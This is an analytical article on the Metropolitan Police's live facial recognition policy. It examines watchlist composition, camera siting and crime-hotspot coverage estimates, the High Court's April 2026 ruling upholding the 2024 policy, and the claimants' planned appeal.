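Even a significant imbalance would not prove the software is biased, because if a watchlist contains mostly Black men, a Black man who walks past has more chances of resembling someone on it. The Met would need to know who was on its watchlists to distinguish this effect from a fault in the software.

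### Who is on the watchlists

Butler asked Chiswick for this information in 2023, arguing that stop and search already discriminates against young Black men and that a system built on discriminatory policing would make the discrimination worse. Chiswick said the Met had no demographic breakdown of its watchlists. She said it chose people by type of crime, deleted each list within 24 hours, and had no policing purpose that would make it lawful to keep the data for such an analysis. She added that the Met would never compile a list that was 90% one demographic group. Butler asked how she could know that if the Met did not measure it.

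Butler had the stronger argument. Choosing people by type of crime does not make a list representative, because the police may suspect or arrest one group more often than another for the same offence. The deletion rule does not prevent a count either, because staff could record the total for each ethnic group before deleting the list. Ethnicity data exists for at least some police pictures, since the Met supplied a large set of images for Mansfield's test and the laboratory classified them by ethnicity.

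Chiswick's claim that there is no policing purpose is also hard to reconcile with what she told peers seven months later, which was that the police have an ongoing duty to consider equality and that a one-off test of the software is not enough to meet it. Counting who is on the watchlists would be an obvious way to keep meeting that duty.

Chiswick made a stronger argument when she suggested to MPs that LFR could reduce officers' own bias, because they no longer have to rely on instinct and their memory of a few photographs to pick someone out of a crowd. Butler's figures give this some support. She said that stop and search finds nothing 80% of the time, whereas about 98% of LFR alerts in most of 2024 were for the right person. The two rates measure different things, but an alert clearly gives an officer a more specific reason to approach someone than a hunch does. Birtwistle thought the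 greater risk at present was that these systems would entrench discrimination. He and Chiswick could both be right, because software can accurately identify people on a watchlist that is itself unfair.

### Where the cameras stand

Thompson told the High Court that the Met often puts its cameras in places with larger Black communities. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, warned in a report that LFR disproportionately affects Black and brown communities, according to the Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026).

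Chiswick says the Met chooses sites by crime, not ethnicity. In 2023 she cited gang violence and knife robbery in Camden, and said that the Met had not yet used LFR in Brixton. Crime is a legitimate reason to choose a place, and residents of a violent area may want the cameras most. But if those areas have larger Black populations, the Met will scan more Black people and stop more of them by mistake, even if the software is equally accurate for all ethnic groups. Under the 2024 policy, authorising officers should consider whether a deployment is likely to have a particular impact on one racial group.

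## Watchlists, camera locations and the High Court ruling

The Met decides whom to look for with its cameras and where to place them, and its critics want firm limits on both. Chiswick told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in May 2023 that such limits existed. She said staff made a new watchlist for each deployment, based on the Met's reason for being in the area, and deleted it afterwards. "This is not a fishing expedition," she said. She also said a watchlist usually had 8,000 or 9,000 people on it, and her critics doubted that the Met could have a specific reason to look for that many people in one place.

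### The argument over "serious" crime

Karen Yeung raised this with the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee that December. The Met had loaded 9,700 images for a deployment at Oxford Circus. She wanted to know how it had justified each one as lawful, necessary and proportionate. She said the Met claimed to list only people wanted for serious crimes, yet none of its eight LFR arrests in 2022 was for a serious crime. Many were for shoplifting or minor drug offences.

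Eight arrests are weak evidence of who was on the lists, because they show only which listed people happened to walk past. But Chiswick's reply confirmed that the lists went beyond what most people would call serious crime. She said that London has many wanted offenders and that a list has layers. For Oxford Street, it might include prolific local shoplifters as well as murderers and rapists from a wider area. She added that persistent shoplifting and threats to staff are serious to a shopkeeper. That is true, but if the meaning of "serious" depends on whom the police consult, the word does little to limit who can be put on a list.

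Yeung also objected that nobody assessed the people on the list one by one. Mark Travis of South Wales Police had explained that staff draw whole categories of people from police systems, and Chiswick said the Met did "absolutely the same". Yeung thought a liberal democracy should justify each decision to put someone on the list. Using categories is easiest to defend for people wanted on a warrant, because a court has already considered each case, and harder to defend for people the police have no grounds to arrest.

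People who are not wanted for arrest can make up most of a watchlist. Baroness Chakrabarti cited a list that Northamptonshire Police used at the Silverstone Grand Prix, with equipment borrowed from South Wales. Only 234 of its 790 names were of people wanted for arrest. This was not a Met list, but Chiswick agreed that wanted criminals were only "one aspect of a watchlist" and also mentioned victims and witnesses.

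### Who may be listed under the 2024 policy

The 2024 policy is much more specific. It allows LFR for three purposes, which the Met calls use cases: policing hotspots, protecting events or critical national infrastructure, and acting on specific intelligence. Holgate and Farbey set out which places and people go with each.

| Use case | Where cameras may stand | Main groups who may be listed |
|---|---|---|
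| Crime hotspot | In the hotspot, or on access routes within about 300 metres | Local suspects in the types of offence found there; suspects in serious crimes; people wanted by the courts; people under certain court orders; offenders under public-protection arrangements |
| Missing person hotspot | As above | All missing people the Met is looking for |
| Protective security | Within about 300 metres of the site or event, or near its transport links | Suspects in serious crimes or crimes that threaten public safety; people wanted by the courts; people with terrorism convictions; people under certain court orders |
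| Specific intelligence | Where intelligence suggests an eligible person is likely to be | Suspects in serious crimes; people wanted by the courts; missing or vulnerable people; some victims of serious crime |

An officer applying to use LFR in a crime hotspot must name the main types of offence there, and the authorising officer must approve them. The types come from 11 groups that include theft, drugs, fraud, criminal damage and immigration offences. The policy settles the argument over shoplifters in Chiswick's favour, though through a published rule rather than a flexible use of the word "serious".

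The police may still list people they have no reason to arrest. Someone under a court order can qualify if breaking it would make them liable to arrest, even if they have obeyed it. The new policy narrowed broad categories such as "victims" and people at "risk of harm", although Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* credits it with removing them. The Met can list a victim of serious crime if it has specific intelligence that the person is likely to be in the area, and if finding them is necessary for an investigation or their safety. It can list vulnerable people on similar intelligence if they need a response to keep them safe.

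### Longer lists, and signs of reuse

The watchlists have grown since Chiswick spoke to MPs. Across the 130 deployments from September 2024 to May 2025, they averaged 15,537 names, nearly twice the usual figure she gave, and ranged from 13,419 to 19,199. No deployment found more than 0.16% of the people on its list, and at least one found nobody.

The shortest list was surprisingly long. If staff built each list mainly around local crime, some places should have needed far fewer names than others. It is more likely that most of the names are of people wanted across London, and that staff add a smaller local group each time. That would fit the layers Chiswick described to peers, but not her description to MPs of each list as "very bespoke".

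The claimants also argued that the Met had used the same watchlist in different places. They pointed to a schedule of deployments from April 2023 to December 2024, in which some lists were exactly the same size. Holgate and Farbey agreed that, with lists of about 10,000 to 17,000 names, this was "not easily explicable as coincidence". But they made no finding, because the claimants had not pleaded the point properly and because it concerned how the Met applied its policy.

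One or two pairs of lists with matching sizes would be weak evidence that the Met reused a list. If list sizes were spread evenly over that range, any two lists would have about a one in 7,000 chance of matching, but 100 lists make 4,950 pairs, so there would be about an even chance of at least one match. Several matches, or matches on neighbouring days, would be much stronger evidence. Reuse would not necessarily break the 24-hour deletion rule, since the Met could use a list twice in one day or run the same selection again. But it would contradict what Chiswick told MPs about making a different list for each place.

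### From Thompson's claim to a test of the new policy

Thompson and Carlo issued their claim on 24 May 2024. Thompson argued that the Met's use of LFR on the day officers stopped him breached his right to private life, because the Met's policy put too few limits on who could be put on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. Carlo made a similar argument about her rights to free expression and assembly.

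On 4 June the Met asked the claimants to pause the case while it carried out a "thorough and detailed" review of its policy. They refused, but a judge granted the pause in July. The Met published the new policy on 11 September, and in November the claimants amended their case to challenge it. In December the two sides agreed a settlement in which the claimants withdrew their original grounds and the Met paid Thompson, so no court has decided whether the Met's use of LFR on him was lawful.

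In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, Carlo said the legal challenge had "already led to a change" in the policy. She may be partly right. The Met had decided on 14 March to hold a review, ten weeks before the claim, so the claim did not start it. But the Met conceded only after the claim began that parts of the old policy were unclear, and the threat of losing in court may have influenced what it changed.

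The High Court heard the remaining challenge on 27 and 28 January 2026. By then the claimants' main complaint was about where the Met could put its cameras.

### How much of London is a crime hotspot?

The 2024 policy defines a crime hotspot as an area about 300 to 500 metres across that is in the top quarter of its police command area for either its crime rate or how fast that rate is rising. According to Chiswick's second witness statement, the Met finds hotspots by laying a fixed grid of hexagons over London, each 400 metres from corner to corner. It scores each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they occurred, then adjusts the score to account for neighbouring hexagons.

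Because crime is compared within each command area, even the safest parts of London have hotspots. A hotspot in a quiet command area may have less crime than an ordinary street in a busy one.

The claimants asked Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, to estimate how much of the city the definition covers. He estimated that hotspots covered 47% of the Met's territory. Another 38% lay within 300 metres of a hotspot, where he assumed the Met could place cameras on access routes, bringing the total to 85%.

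Chiswick replied that Utley had counted back gardens, business premises and the River Thames. The policy also allows cameras only on access routes, not everywhere within 300 metres. The Met's analysts found that hotspots covered 25% of London, and that the places within them where a camera could stand covered only 7.6%. She thought even this was too high, because their model could not account for narrow pavements or trees that block the view. Utley then looked only at roads, tracks, paths and roadsides, and found that 52% of that area was inside hotspots and another 10% was on access routes, or 62% in all.

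| Estimate | What it counts | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Utley, 85% | Hotspots and everything within 300 metres | All land |
| Utley, 62% | Roads and paths in hotspots or on access routes | All roads and paths |
| Chiswick, 25% | Hotspots | All land |
| Chiswick, 7.6% | Places in hotspots where a camera could stand | All land |

The last figure is small partly because it compares streets with all of London's land, most of which no camera could cover. If streets and paths made up a fifth of London, for example, 7.6% of the land would be 38% of the streets. That is still below Utley's 52% for roads in hotspots, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 62% and 7.6%. The share of streets is a more useful measure of how hard the cameras are to avoid.

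The two sides also disagreed about how many areas count as hotspots. The policy has two tests, joined by "and/or", and each picks out a quarter of areas. Hotspots therefore cover 25% of areas if both tests pick the same ones, 50% if they pick entirely different ones, and about 44% if the tests are unrelated. Utley's 47% is near the top of this range and Chiswick's 25% is at the bottom. The three scores she described all measure how much crime an area has, not how fast it is rising, which may explain her lower figure. If so, the Met's map showed where it was then choosing to look, and the policy would let it look in more areas.

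The claimants most wanted to prove that the Met could pick almost any crowded place and wait for somebody on the watchlist to pass, but neither side measured this. Chiswick accepted that crime and crowds often go together, but said the Met does not choose places by footfall. The cameras scanned about 97 faces a minute at the Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush and about nine a minute at Thornton Heath, and both were hotspots. Tower Bridge, Knightsbridge and Tate Modern were busy but did not qualify. Her examples show that the rule excludes some crowded places, but they do not show how many it excludes.

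### Why the judges set the figures aside

Holgate and Farbey refused to admit Utley's reports. In their view, a policy's lawfulness depends on whether clear rules govern officers' decisions, not on how much of London it covers. The claimants had not challenged the choice of the top quarter, and their solicitors had not asked Utley to study footfall. The judges therefore did not find his estimates wrong. But Big Brother Watch went too far when it said after the ruling that its expert evidence "showed" the policy covers most of the city, since the court had not accepted that evidence.

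The judges also rejected most of Carlo's evidence. They accepted that she knew a great deal about LFR in practice, but said she wrote as an advocate, not an independent expert. They disregarded the opinions that filled most of her first statement and refused to admit her third and fifth. They also refused to admit Chiswick's third statement, a reply to Utley and Carlo. They sympathised with her wish to reply, but likened her exchange with Utley to "a game of ping pong" that had drifted away from the legal issues. However, they relied on Chiswick's second statement and called her remarks on footfall "powerful".

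### Why the policy passed

The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The claimants accepted that the policy was published and comprehensible, so the remaining quality-of-law question was whether it was foreseeable and prevented arbitrary decisions. A broad discretion can meet that standard unless its scope depends in practice on the will of the officer using it. The judges, following an earlier case, described such decisions as made on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection".

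The judges, Holgate and Farbey, compared LFR with two stop-and-search powers. The European Court of Human Rights had condemned the first, a Terrorism Act 2000 power, because an officer could stop anyone on a hunch. The UK Supreme Court had upheld the second, aimed at knives and other weapons, which required a reasonable belief, a defined area and a written record. They thought the 2024 policy was much more like the second. An officer has to apply in writing for a deployment, a more senior officer has to authorise it, and a commander can stop it at any time.

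The claimants objected that "operational experience", which the Met can count as evidence of a hotspot, is too subjective. The judges read the phrase as the force's collective knowledge, not one officer's intuition, and noted that it still has to point to an area in the top quarter.

Their main reason was that the policy's limits work together. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) describes them as "clear, interlocking and cumulative constraints" on why the Met uses LFR, whom it looks for and where. For example, if a hotspot has many robberies, the Met can put local robbery suspects on the watchlist, which links the people it looks for to the place.

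Dan Squires KC, who represented the claimants and had earlier represented Edward Bridges, argued that this link was too loose, because someone who lived and committed crimes in south-west London could be on a list for north-east London. Anya Proops KC, for the Met, conceded that the policy requires no local connection for suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts or offenders under public-protection arrangements. The judges answered that, as long as police have good reason to use the cameras to look for some people, adding others to the list does not intrude further on innocent passers-by.

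That is a weak point in the ruling, because a longer list produces more false alerts. In the test the judges cited, the false alert rate was ten times higher with 10,000 names than with 1,000. The extra risk to any one person is small at the Met's current settings, but it is a reason to ask whether each group needs to be on every list.

The judges also relied on the policy's proportionality check. Before each deployment, an authorising officer must consider whether the deployment is likely to achieve its purpose, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the benefits justify the effect on people's rights. A deployment is harder to justify if it affects more people. The officer must also take special care near places such as clinics, schools and places of worship. Squires said this merely told the police to obey the law, but the judges thought the guidance, including its warning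 about deterring protesters, was practical enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The check may well make officers think harder, but the police carry it out themselves.

Courts expect more precise rules for more intrusive powers, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, supporting the claimants, argued that advances in technology required a reassessment of how intrusive LFR is. The judges saw no significant change since the Bridges case, which had placed LFR between keeping photographs and keeping fingerprints or DNA in intrusiveness. They added that the Met has no interest in most of the people it scans. They declined to consider permanent cameras or links to CCTV, which they regarded as speculation about the future, although the Met's pilot of static cameras in Croydon was already under way when they heard the case.

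### What the court left open

Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the judges did not decide whether its benefits justify scanning so many people. They also did not decide whether officers follow the policy, so Carlo's complaints about signs and the apparent reuse of watchlists fell outside the case.

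The claimants also raised no issue under the public sector equality duty, which requires the police to consider how their decisions affect different groups. Squires suggested that the policy could lead to more cameras in areas where ethnic minorities live, but the judges said he had "no more than faintly asserted" discrimination. They accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could fail the quality-of-law test. A case with evidence about where the cameras go and whom officers stop could therefore still succeed.

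The Commission believes that responsible use of LFR can help prevent crime, but it wants clear rules to ensure that police use it only when necessary and proportionate, with stronger justification for using it at protests. The judges said these concerns might be important but were not the question before them.

### Reactions and the appeal

The Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, called the ruling a "significant and important victory for public safety", according to Nub News' *Met Police win landmark court case over use of live facial recognition*. Clarke reported for LBC that Rowley denied the force had expanded its use of LFR too quickly. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quotes the Met as saying that the court had found its use of LFR lawful and "supported by strong safeguards". This fairly describes the judges' view of the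 written policy, but they did not test the safeguards in practice.

Carlo called the judgment disappointing, and Thompson said he had decided to appeal. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that both claimants intended to appeal, whereas Big Brother Watch wrote about supporting Thompson's appeal and began raising money for it.

Carlo said the appeal would seek to reserve LFR for "the most serious cases". The claimants asked for less than that in January, and the judges remarked that Squires had not named any specific safeguard that the policy lacked. That restriction would also be hard to win, because the Court of Appeal did not think in the Bridges case that the law required police to limit watchlists to serious criminals, and it normally follows its own decisions. By early December 2026, there had been no public report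 of a decision on permission to appeal or of a hearing.
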